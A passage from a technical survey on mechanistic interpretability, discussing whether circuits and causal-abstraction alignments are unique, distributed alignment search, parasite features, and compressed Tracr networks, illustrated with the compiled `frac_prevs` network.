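The original network also holds the same variable in more than one place, since the token dimension for "x" already contains the marks before MLP 1 runs. MLP 1 adds up the table entries for whichever letter dimensions are on, and only the entry for "x" is nonzero, so in effect it copies that dimension into `is_x`. We again use the base x a c x and the source a x x a. If we write the source's values, 0, 1, 1, 0, into the token dimension for "x" after Attn 1, MLP 1 copies them and the network outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, as it did when we swapped `is_x` itself.

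The variable `frac_prevs` likewise fits the same dimension after Attn 2 or after MLP 2. Because each variable fits in two places, the correct program has at least four perfect alignments. Méloux and colleagues count one algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, so by their standard even this simple network is not identifiable.

The compiler's labels place `is_x` after MLP 1, and this is the alignment it used to build the network. That does not make the earlier alignment false, since the token dimension carries the mark and MLP 1 uses it, so an evaluator who marks the earlier location wrong is measuring agreement with the labels.

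### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a language model, but several researchers have looked for alternative circuits. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. One question required a model to get from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from there to the villain, Scar. Overwriting the 12 neurons with their values from the question about the hero changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". In one model, overwriting four of the 12 was enough. Overwriting the full group changed the answer on 10 questions in one model, 10 in another and 8 in a third. On 3, 7 and 7 of those questions, respectively, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This shows that the subsets suffice to *change* an answer, which is a weaker claim than that they suffice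 to produce it.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits by penalising a new circuit for every connection it reused. On the name-completing task in GPT-2, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each got every example right with the rest of the model zeroed. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their union.

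A search without such a penalty can find circuits that overlap more. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports 12 runs from different random starts on each of three GPT-2 tasks, and the resulting circuits mostly overlapped by 50% to 70%. The success criterion seems to explain part of the difference in overlap. Chen and colleagues ran the same pruning method on the name task and found that any two circuits overlapped by at least 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, as the method originally required. The lowest overlap was 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the task right. A stricter criterion leaves fewer circuits to choose from, as the comparison between XOR and `frac_prevs` also suggests.

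Chen and colleagues object that Tracr benchmarks are built on the assumption of one correct circuit. This assumption is harmless for `frac_prevs`, apart from the choice of ablation. The objection applies more strongly to a researcher who sees a method recover the unique circuit of a compiled network and concludes that the circuit the method finds in GPT-2 must also be unique.

### Many circuits, one mechanism?

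Two circuits may differ because the model is doing two different things or because a search described the same thing in two ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tries to separate these possibilities with a copying task. The model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some distracting words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and there was also a mixed control condition. The rule for getting the answer was the same in all five conditions. Running ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

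The circuits differed from band to band, but most of the variation came from rerunning the search on fresh examples. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, while two from the same band shared only 38.5%. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also somewhat larger.

The researchers then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits do. They took the connections that ACDC had found for only one band and added them to the common core, the connections shared by all five conditions. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, whereas connections specialized for rare words, for example, should have helped mainly with rare words. In every model but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at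 least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the tests could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two known routes to the answer. One cue meant the model should look up the answer in the prompt, and the other meant it should recall it from a memorised table. In six models, they first confirmed by ablation that different groups of components handled the two cues. Circuits for different cues overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on one cue, and connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

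The shared connections in the Pythia models contain most of a well-known copying mechanism. Some heads attend to the previous token, and later heads use their output to find the earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. The circuits are the same when described only as "find the earlier match and copy the next word", although their lists of connections differ.

The transfer results are the best evidence for a single mechanism. The paper also swapped activations between bands and found that the model gave the source's answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. These swaps are weaker evidence because they worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24. By then the model may already have computed the answer, and a swap would carry it over however the model had arrived at it. The evidence is also weaker for the largest model, where the connections common to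 all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, so the single mechanism is not a fixed list of connections that every circuit contains.

The paper separates three sources of variation: an unstable search, several minimal circuits with the same function, and several independent routes inside the model. Its results directly support the first two but are only compatible with the third. Only the third would be a property of the network independent of the search.

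Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, challenges the view that such circuits are interchangeable. Mahale varied seven choices in circuit discovery, such as the ablation and the evaluation metric, on the name-completing task in GPT-2. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, which is hardly more than chance given how often each was right. Circuits that carried out the same computation should tend to fail on the same examples.

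However, the two studies compared circuits of very different quality. All the copying circuits in the four larger Pythia models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest were 51% accurate, about what guessing between two names would give. Inaccurate circuits can fail in unrelated ways even if the model has only one mechanism. Mahale's largest circuits reached 95% accuracy but still made different mistakes from one another, which is evidence against treating them as exact substitutes.

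A coarser description can also help when comparing separate networks. Schiffman trained three transformers on the same random process with four states. Their weights were almost unrelated, but each network had a three-dimensional part of its activations that was enough for the task, and these parts carried nearly identical information in different coordinates. A coarse description can omit important details, though. On modular addition, "it rotates points around a circle" was true of every network, but the frequencies differed, and an engineer who wanted to change one of the networks would need to know its frequencies.

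### Accepting any explanation that works

One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict what the network does and let people control it. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Both locations of `is_x` meet this standard. A researcher who wants the network to treat an "a" as an "x" can edit either location, as long as the edit is made at the right layer.

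The standard depends on which predictions count. An explanation of the network with two `aggregate` heads that describes only the first head predicts every output correctly, but it also suggests that removing that head will make the output wrong, which is false. Many of the XOR circuits probably give conflicting predictions in the same way, because each implies something about what happens when a particular neuron is removed. Including such predictions in the test would rule out some of the circuits. Compiled networks suit this approach well, since an evaluator can remove every combination of parts and check the results.

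### Choosing the smallest

Another response is to prefer the smallest explanation. This works for the `frac_prevs` circuit. Of the 2,048 sets of connections with zero error, only one has as few as four connections, and those four are the ones the program uses. The rule is less reliable when parts can substitute for each other or cancel each other out.

"Smallest" can also mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) illustrate this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a toy network of six nodes. One node holds the input x₂, two hold x₁, two hold x₁ ⊕ x₂ (⊕ is XOR), and one always holds 0. The network combines all six values with XOR. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is x₂.

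| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some particular node breaks it | every node except the 0 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of nodes breaks it | x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | no working circuit has fewer nodes | x₂ |

A search that deletes one node at a time, as ACDC does with connections, never reaches the last row. It can remove the node that holds 0, but deleting any one of the remaining nodes then changes the output, so the search stops at five nodes although one is enough. Requiring subset-minimality does not give a unique answer either. Four circuits with two nodes are subset-minimal, because there are two copies of each value, and so is the circuit with one node.

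The one-node circuit is the smallest, but it describes the network poorly. In this circuit, x₂ passes straight through, which makes the other five nodes look irrelevant. However, removing just one copy of x₁ from the full network gives wrong answers.

The cautious author's program has a similar problem. Under zero ablation, it has two equally small minimal circuits, each containing one of the two `aggregate` heads. Minimality gives no reason to prefer either, and neither matches the program, which uses both heads. In a compiled network, the missing head would count as an error against a reference circuit that lists both, but nobody would notice it in a trained network, which has no such reference.

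Choosing the shortest *algorithm* can give the wrong answer even without redundancy. The shorter `frac_prevs` program also fits the complement network if we read each mark as its opposite and treat the subtraction as a change of notation. Always choosing the shortest program that passes the causal test would therefore give a three-line program for a network compiled from four lines, and would omit what MLP 2 does. The smallest *circuit* for the same network correctly includes MLP 2.

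Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures may rank explanations differently. None of them helps choose between two explanations that differ only in which of two similar neurons they name, as in the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, and ask whether anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node.

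Circuit size is still a useful guide. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies trained transformers in which most weights are zero, and treats circuit size as only a proxy for how well people can understand a circuit. For three tasks, the researchers spent about a day per circuit removing leftover nodes by hand and testing their descriptions of the rest.

### Requiring several things at once

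Méloux and colleagues favour combining criteria. Full causal abstraction would also require an explanation to justify leaving components out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add virtues from the philosophy of science, such as success on data not used to form the explanation and being hard to adjust after the fact.

For `frac_prevs`, such a combination narrows the possible explanations considerably. Suppose an explanation must match the network's outputs, pass every interchange intervention, name a component for each step it describes, and include no component that the network can do without. The table of all 1,364 answers fails because it describes no steps. The circuits with idle layers fail because the network can do without those layers. The complement program fails if the evaluator requires a component to perform the subtraction.

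Both locations of `is_x` remain possible. Also testing every activation outside the alignment would not distinguish them, because the source program fails that test with either location. To rule out the earlier location, an evaluator would have to add the requirement that a variable is located where a component first writes it to a dimension reserved for it, which is how Tracr happens to lay out its networks.

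## Whether passing the causal test singles out one program

The three-letter program, which marks a, b and c separately and subtracts their fractions from 1, failed the causal test on the `frac_prevs` network because its three variables could not share the `is_x` dimension. The same program passes if a researcher may also look for variables in combinations of dimensions, so the result depends on where the test allows a variable to be.

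Each position in the residual stream after MLP 1 can be described in new coordinates that keep the dimensions for a, b and c but replace the value of `is_x` with the total `is_x` + a + b + c. No information is lost, since subtracting the three letters from the total gives `is_x` back. The first three coordinates stand for the program's three variables. With x a c x as the base and x x c x as the source, swapping `is_a` changes the second position from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0, 1). Converting back gives `is_x` = 1 − 0 − 0 − 0 = 1 at that position. The network then outputs 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4, which matches the three-letter program's output under the same swap. Every other swap works too, because Attn 2 only averages the marks, so the IIA is 100%.

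The change of coordinates subtracts three letters from a total, and no component of the network does. The number of programs that pass the test therefore depends on which changes of coordinates the test allows.

### Four classes of alignment map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call such a change of coordinates an alignment map, φ. It must be reversible so that the researcher can return to the network's own coordinates after a swap. Each class of maps corresponds to a different assumption about how networks store information.

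| Maps allowed | Assumption about the network | Three-letter program on `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons: φ(h) = h | each variable has neurons of its own | fails |
| Rotations: φ(h) = Wh, with W orthogonal | each variable has directions of its own, at right angles to the others | fails, if the map uses only the letter dimensions and `is_x` |
| Invertible linear maps: φ(h) = Mh | each variable has directions of its own, at any angle | passes |
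| Any reversible function | none | passes |

The step from rotations to general linear maps looks small, but it matters. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, write the effect of swapping one coordinate as

h′ = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w.

Here h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. The swap reads how far the two inputs differ along r, then moves the base that far along w. In a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector. In a general linear map, they can point in different directions and w can be longer, so a swap can read along one direction, write along another, and amplify the difference. The three-letter program needs such a swap, which reads the dimension for "a" and writes to `is_x` as well.

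### Distributed alignment search

In a trained network, nobody knows the right coordinates in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others developed, learns them:

1. The researcher picks a program, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, and starts from a random map φ.
2. For a base and a source input, the researcher runs the program with the variable swapped. Its answer is the target.
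3. The network runs on both inputs up to the chosen layer. The researcher applies φ to both sets of activations, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, applies φ in reverse, and lets the network finish.
4. Gradient descent adjusts φ to bring the network's output closer to the target. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many such pairs, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

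DAS originally used rotations. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called boundless DAS, in which the search also learns how many coordinates a variable needs.

The target in step 2 comes from the program, and the search adjusts φ until the network reproduces it. Sutter and colleagues point out that DAS mostly ignores how the internal values translate into the program's values, and treats a low error on the outputs as sufficient evidence. If φ is flexible enough, the search can encode the program in φ itself.

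### The theorem that any program fits

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, any program that computes the network's function passes every interchange intervention under some reversible map φ. `frac_prevs` meets these assumptions more clearly than most trained networks do, although the researchers did not have compiled networks in mind.

| Assumption | Meaning | `frac_prevs` |
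|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | someone could list all the inputs | there are 1,364 |
| Injectivity | different inputs give different activations at every layer | the letter dimensions keep their values to the end |
| Surjectivity | at every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer | overwriting the `frac_prevs` dimension gives any answer |
| Matching order | the program's variables fit into the layers in order, with a neuron to spare in each | only programs with too many successive steps fail to fit |
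| Correctness | the network solves the task | it does so on every input |

The theorem is about networks that choose between classes, but `frac_prevs` outputs numbers, so we have to round each answer to the nearest possible fraction. The second and third assumptions are less certain for trained networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers are almost surely injective before training, and they concede that some language models may be unable to produce every word in their vocabulary.

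The proof is easiest to understand through an absurd program. Suppose someone claims that the network first records whether the input contains an odd or even number of b's, then outputs the right fractions if the record matches the letters and zeros if it doesn't. On ordinary inputs the record always matches, so this parity program never makes a mistake.

To make the network pass, we number the 256 four-letter inputs and choose a φ that turns the activations for input 12 after MLP 1 into a vector with 12 in every coordinate, and does the same for the other inputs. We assign one coordinate, here the first, to the parity record. That coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines the parity. Copying it from input 7 into the vector for input 12 gives (7, 12, 12, 12, …). No input produces this vector, so we can choose which activations the inverse of φ turns it into. The vector identifies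 both the source and the base, so we can look up the parity program's answer for this swap and choose activations that make the network give the same answer. If the answer is all zeros, we choose activations without any marks and put an unusual number such as 0.37 in the unused "a" dimension, so that they differ from the activations for any other pair. There are 65,280 pairs of different inputs, and each gets its own number.

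The general proof does this layer by layer, and it works even for a countably infinite set of inputs, because such a set can't exhaust the real numbers. The network contributes only the ability to tell inputs apart and to produce any answer. The parity program runs entirely inside φ, and Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

### Near-perfect scores in untrained networks

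Even if a map exists, it may be impossible to learn from a reasonable amount of data. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran DAS with three kinds of map: single neurons, orthogonal maps, and reversible neural networks whose depth and width they could vary.

They first trained a small three-layer network to compare pairs. With linear maps, IIA for the usual program fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments, which could suggest that the network holds the two intermediate results in its first two layers and then merges them. With a reversible ten-layer network as the map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the network held those results. The most complex map still reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

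The second was the name-completing task. The program uses one intermediate variable to record whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, then chooses the answer based on that variable. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learn the task, but the program aligned perfectly with an untrained copy at every size. In the largest model, which starts to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, a map with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA throughout training.

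A network that gets the task wrong can score 100% on IIA, even though the theorem assumes that it gets the task right. This is possible because IIA tests usually draw two different inputs, and φ can then send the mixture wherever the program requires. Swapping an input with itself changes nothing, whatever φ is, so the network must fail on those pairs. An evaluator should therefore report ordinary accuracy alongside IIA. That check would expose the untrained Pythia models, but not the parity program.

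The theorem's result did not always appear in practice. One deliberately odd program for the comparison task only copied the first object and then computed the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the reversible network was too small, since the information about the first object was present.

### Dormant directions and the null space

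The theorem alone would cast little doubt on most published work, which uses linear maps. But researchers also disagree about some of the directions that rotations find. *Parasite Features* recounts an "interpretability illusion," described by Makelov and colleagues in 2024, that combines two perpendicular directions. One separates the inputs but lies in the network's null space, so moving along it has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, which means that it does not separate the inputs but would change the output if the activations moved along it. Swapping activations along a direction between the two uses the difference between inputs along the first to move the activations along the second, which changes the output.

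The `frac_prevs` network has a pair like this. After MLP 1, no layer reads the token dimension for "x", and the `frac_prevs` dimension is 0 on every input until Attn 2 runs. Suppose a researcher checks only the third answer on x a c x, and swaps along a direction tilted about 21 degrees from the token dimension towards the `frac_prevs` dimension. If the source has an "x" in third place, the swap adds 1/3 to the `frac_prevs` dimension there. The third answer rises from 1/3 to 2/3, as it would if the "c" had been marked as an "x". Checking the fourth answer too would reveal the mistake, because it stays at 1/2 when it should rise to 3/4.

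Makelov and colleagues consider such results unfaithful because they exploit the null space. Wu and colleagues replied that using the null space is not a fault in itself, because the direction in which an earlier layer represents a variable need not be orthogonal to everything that later layers ignore. A faithful representation can therefore lie partly in the null space.

`frac_prevs` supports them here. After MLP 1, the token dimension for "x" still matches `is_x`. A swap along the diagonal between them, from an "x" to a "c", moves both from 0 to 1, and every later answer is right. The edit gives `is_x` the correct value even though the diagonal lies half in a dimension that nothing reads, so rejecting every direction that touches the null space would reject this one too. The 21-degree direction is wrong for a different reason. It leaves `is_x` unchanged and corrects only one answer, by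 a route that the network never uses for marks.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* shifts the argument from the null space to whether the two directions are related. In its opening thought experiment, a language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Someone adds a neuron that holds −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. But an alignment map can pick the direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping the value along this direction from "The woman next to the counter" to "The man next to the counter" then pushes the model's output from "is" towards "are", as if gender determined the verb's number.

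A compiled network has neurons like this without anyone adding them. The following example on `frac_prevs` is not one of the paper's experiments. Suppose we swap the value along the diagonal of the "a" dimension and `is_x` after MLP 1, with x a c x as the base and x a a x as the source. At the third position, both dimensions are 0 in the base, while in the source "a" is 1 and `is_x` is 0. The swap adds half of the difference in "a" to each dimension, so `is_x` moves from 0 to 1/2. The network's outputs change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 1, 1/2, 1/2, 5/8, even though the program does not distinguish "a" from "c" and the network gives identical outputs for both inputs without the swap.

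Any single direction in this plane can transfer at most half a mark from "a" to `is_x`, because a rotation cannot amplify. A general linear map can read "a" and write a whole mark, or remove one, as in the alignment for the three-letter program.

The paper calls a unit vector ψ a *discriminative direction* for a feature if, for some threshold δ > 0, ⟨ψ, h⟩ is above δ on every input that has the feature and below −δ on every input that lacks it. It calls ψ a *steering direction* for a behaviour if the network shows the behaviour whenever ⟨ψ, h⟩ is above some threshold and the opposite behaviour whenever ⟨ψ, h⟩ is below minus that threshold. A map has found a parasite feature when it uses a discriminative direction to push activations along a causally independent steering direction.

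The weak point is the term "causally independent", which the paper defines only informally. It gives two conditions that should each be enough in general: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as gender and number, or moving along one direction does not affect where the other changes the output. The first condition relies on a person's judgement of what is unrelated, but in a compiled network an evaluator can read this from the weights.

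*Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can join the two directions whenever the inputs form clusters that are tight enough:

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / 2δ_disc.

On the left, ε_gap is the smallest distance between any input's activations and a steering threshold, and ε_spread is the width of the wider cluster along the discriminative direction. On the right, ε_max is the farthest any input lies along the steering direction, and the two δs are the thresholds. The condition ensures that a swap between clusters pushes far enough to flip the output, while a swap within a cluster does not. Rotations need a stricter condition because the gap between the clusters must supply the whole push without amplification.

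### Gender, carrying and sentiment

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each was a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the coordinates. In the first task, the researchers trained these maps to make a masculine subject produce a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. In Pythia-1B, these maps produced strong effects across layers and did better than rotations.

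The new maps scored higher than rotations in one of two other models. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which a swap shifts the odds between the two verb forms. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the new maps and 2.03 with rotations, which means the odds shifted by factors of about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the best scores were 2.46 and 2.53, so the extra flexibility made no real difference. One explanation, which the paper leaves open, is that rotations find parasites in that model too. Genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B scored 4.3 at its best layer.

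This parasite would mislead no one, because nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender. The second task is more worrying, because the MIB benchmark had proposed its variable as plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4 and, because the result exceeds 9, carries a one into the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a "carry" variable, swapping in its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Although the model gets more than 99% of these sums right, rotations could not find such a variable. The new maps, however, aligned it successfully.

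Three further results suggest that what they found was a parasite:

- When the researchers moved activations around in the learned plane, the two kinds of sum separated along one diagonal, and the answer changed along the other. For genuine number agreement, the inputs already lay in the regions that matched their outputs.
- Removing the plane lowered accuracy on additions from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes gave 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model may have compensated for the loss, as the paper acknowledges.
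- The same information about carrying could be made to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy each time.

The last of these is the most convincing. No method of addition adds 7 to the result when there is a carry, so if that variable passes the test as readily as the real one, passing is little evidence for either. Llama might still encode a carry variable non-linearly, so the result does not show that it lacks one.

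In a third task, the model had to give the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map to detect whether the subject was food or entertainment and to use this to control the answer. On sentences made entirely of words absent from the map's training data, swaps shifted the odds by a factor of 37 on average.

### Restricting or penalising the map

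The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. The compiler's layout justifies this restriction for an uncompressed Tracr network. If the evaluator allows only single dimensions, the three-letter program and the parity program both fail the causal test.

A trained network gives no such guarantee. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the features are linear, but they cite evidence that some are not, since language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A test restricted to rotations may then reject a true explanation because it assumes too much about how networks store information, while a looser test accepts almost any explanation. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

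A compromise is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. The Pythia results suggest that complexity is informative. As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient for perfect IIA, and the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear result for this reason, but admit they cannot formally justify the intuition. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

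Researchers had the same argument about probes some years ago, because a powerful classifier can learn to compute a property from the activations even if the network never does. They proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and penalising the length of its description, but never settled on one answer. Parasites make the choice even harder, because the maps used to find them add just a two-by-two matrix to a rotation of the whole residual stream, which would hardly change any reasonable penalty.

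### Testing on new inputs

The lookup table in the proof of the theorem cannot handle inputs it does not contain. Learned maps can have the same weakness. In the name-completing task, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, and its IIA was low. They conclude that generalisation should be central to such tests.

This remedy works well against memorisation but badly against parasites. The sentiment map generalised to new nouns and adjectives because both of its directions are real. The model distinguishes food from entertainment, and something controls how it classifies sentiment. Only the link between the two is false, and it comes from the map, which is the same for every input.

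In a small compiled network such as `frac_prevs`, a researcher can catch a lookup table by holding back some of the 1,364 inputs while learning a map. But the three-letter program would still pass on the held-back inputs, since its alignment is exact on all 1,364.

### Finding out where the match fails

Li and colleagues use a different approach for alignments that work only some of the time. An IIA of 78% could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere, or right for one kind of input and wrong for another. They keep the inputs that the network answers correctly and draw a graph that connects two inputs if swaps in both directions match the program. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

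They tried this on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to evaluate the logical formula "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between tokens. At one early location, the final answer appeared to be present, with an IIA of about 78%. The inputs split into two groups according to whether "A and B" was true. When it is false, the answer is C, so a location that holds only C looks as if it holds the answer. The researchers therefore looked for "A and B" as a separate variable, and they uncovered A by repeating the procedure on that variable.

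Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes "(A and B) or C" and not the equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)". That conclusion depends on the limits DAS placed on the map. The theorem implies that a sufficiently flexible map could find "A or C" in the same network.

High agreement within a group can also be weak evidence. Suppose a researcher wrongly places `is_x` on the diagonal of "a" and `is_x`, and swaps one position at a time. The network then matches the source program only when the two letters are the same, or when one is "b" and the other "c", and in those cases the swap has nothing to transfer. Li and colleagues found something similar when they looked for the language of a city in Llama 3.1 8B. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping English for English should not change the answer, so the failures between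 languages are more informative. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction does not represent language in general.

In another task, Gemma 2 2B was given ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to output the name of the person who filled a given container. The hypothesis that it finds the right statement by position held for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for the six in between.

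The method works only when there are failures to analyze. An alignment with an IIA of 100% puts every input in one group, so the method would reveal no problem with the three-letter program.

### When a variable's location is fixed

The theorem about blocks by Zaghw and colleagues explains what is wrong with that alignment. The alignment's total mixes `is_x` with the letters, which no harmless relabelling does. In the new coordinates, setting `is_x` to 1 requires knowing which letter is present, so this variable from the source program no longer has a separate place.

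Some learning methods can recover each variable's group of dimensions, up to a harmless relabelling, from data that meet certain assumptions. Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the practical benefit with small networks that learned to compress and reconstruct artificial data. They used one network as a reference and kept the four of ten others that reconstructed the data well enough to use. They then changed one concept in the reference network and translated the edit into each of the four. The edited outputs were nearly as accurate as ordinary reconstructions.

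The theorem has two limits. First, it takes the groups and a correct abstraction as given, so it cannot be used to locate a variable in a network that nobody understands. Second, a map that mixes groups must break some abstraction but may leave a particular one intact, so mixing is a reason to suspect an error but does not prove one. For example, suppose a program uses only whether two bits differ. Flipping both bits whenever a third bit is 1 mixes in outside information, but the two bits still differ exactly when they did before.

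### What the compiler's record adds

For a compiled network, Tracr's labels record the groups, and the weights show what each layer reads. An evaluator can therefore check what the swaps in DAS's learned map read and write. For the three-letter program, this check reveals two facts that a perfect IIA score would not reveal. The map reads the "a" dimension after MLP 1, when nothing else in the network does. It also produces marks that the network never produces by itself, since swapping an "a" into the place of a "c" sets `is_x` to −1.

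The record also helps an evaluator choose between checks that seem equally good in a trained network. In Llama, the researchers removed the whole plane that their map had found, and accuracy hardly changed. The same check on the plane of "a" and `is_x` would break the `frac_prevs` network because the plane includes `is_x`. An evaluator might take this as a sign that the feature is genuine. Removing only the "a" dimension, which is the direction that the swap reads, changes no answers, and this is the right result.

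An evaluator should check whether each swap gives the program's variable, in its recorded place, the value that the program would have. This is fairer than simply requiring a learned direction to match the label. The diagonal of the "x" dimension and `is_x` does not match the label, but it passes this check because every swap along it leaves the right value in `is_x`. The three-letter map fails the check.

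A known program also lets an evaluator measure how often a method accepts a wrong program. The evaluator can run DAS on a compiled network with the source program and with several wrong programs that give the same answers, then repeat the test with increasingly flexible maps. Maps that let the wrong programs pass are too permissive for that network. In a trained network, the nearest substitute is to repeat the search on a copy with random weights. As the Pythia results show, a high score on that copy means that the map accounts for the result, but a low score does not rule out a parasite, because an untrained copy may lack the directions that a parasite depends on.

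## Compiled models that have been compressed or retrained

The compiler's labels are reliable only while the weights stay as Tracr wrote them, and researchers have good reasons to change the weights. Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and every variable has its own axes. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can tune a circuit-finding method on networks so unlike trained ones.

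Lindner and colleagues suggest the mildest remedy, which is to rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match. Each variable still has its own directions, and whoever chose the rotation can undo it, so the source program describes the network as accurately as before. Compression and retraining are riskier because gradient descent sets the new weights and may not preserve everything the program specifies.

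### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues compress a stream of D dimensions to d dimensions with a single matrix W, which has D rows and d columns. When a layer writes a vector y of D numbers, the compressed network adds yW, which has only d numbers, to its stream. When a layer reads the stream z, it receives zWᵀ, which has D numbers again. Every layer uses the same W. The layers' own weights stay frozen, and gradient descent trains only W, to minimise the average over inputs of

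L_out + L_layer, where L_layer = Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))².

L_out measures how far the compressed network's answer is from the original's. In L_layer, hᵢ(x) is the output of layer i in the original network and ĥᵢ(x) is its output in the compressed one. A network trained on L_out alone could reach the right answer through different intermediate steps, so L_layer pushes it to keep the original ones. Training a separate matrix for each layer, or unfreezing the weights, might give more realistic networks but would enforce the program less strictly.

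The `frac_prevs` network shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with practically no loss of accuracy, but smaller versions were less accurate. Lindner and colleagues could see what W had done because they knew what each original dimension meant. The eight-dimensional version dropped the letters a, b and c and mostly kept separate directions for `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the token dimension for "x". The five position dimensions overlapped, which does little harm because a token is never in two positions at once. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which activations vary most, did not separate the needed variables from the unneeded ones in this way.

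The program still describes this network fairly well, but the compiler's labels do not. `is_x` and the token dimension for "x" now share part of the space, probably because they carry almost the same information. Overwriting one therefore also changes the other somewhat, which did not happen in the original network.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) repeats the experiment with programs that reverse and sort sequences, adding a step that sets negative values to zero so that small overlaps cancel out. It uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many features a network uses. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at once. The number of effective features is F = e^H(p), where pᵢ is feature i's share of all activation and H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy of these shares. Twelve equally active features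 give F = 12, and F is lower if a few of them dominate.

Compressed Tracr networks and transformers trained from scratch both used about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversing network has 45 dimensions, so it didn't need most of them. The networks failed when compressed further. The matching counts suggest that compression brings a compiled network closer to a trained one in size, but networks with the same number of features can still use different ones. The paper calls these findings preliminary.

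### One-hot or number: the case of target_pos

The compressed `sort_unique` network sorted lists with nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`, the variable that holds each token's place in the sorted list. The compiled network stores it as a one-hot vector, with one dimension for each position, while the compressed network seems to store it as a number in a single dimension. This kind of change goes beyond layout, and it happened even though L_layer penalises it.

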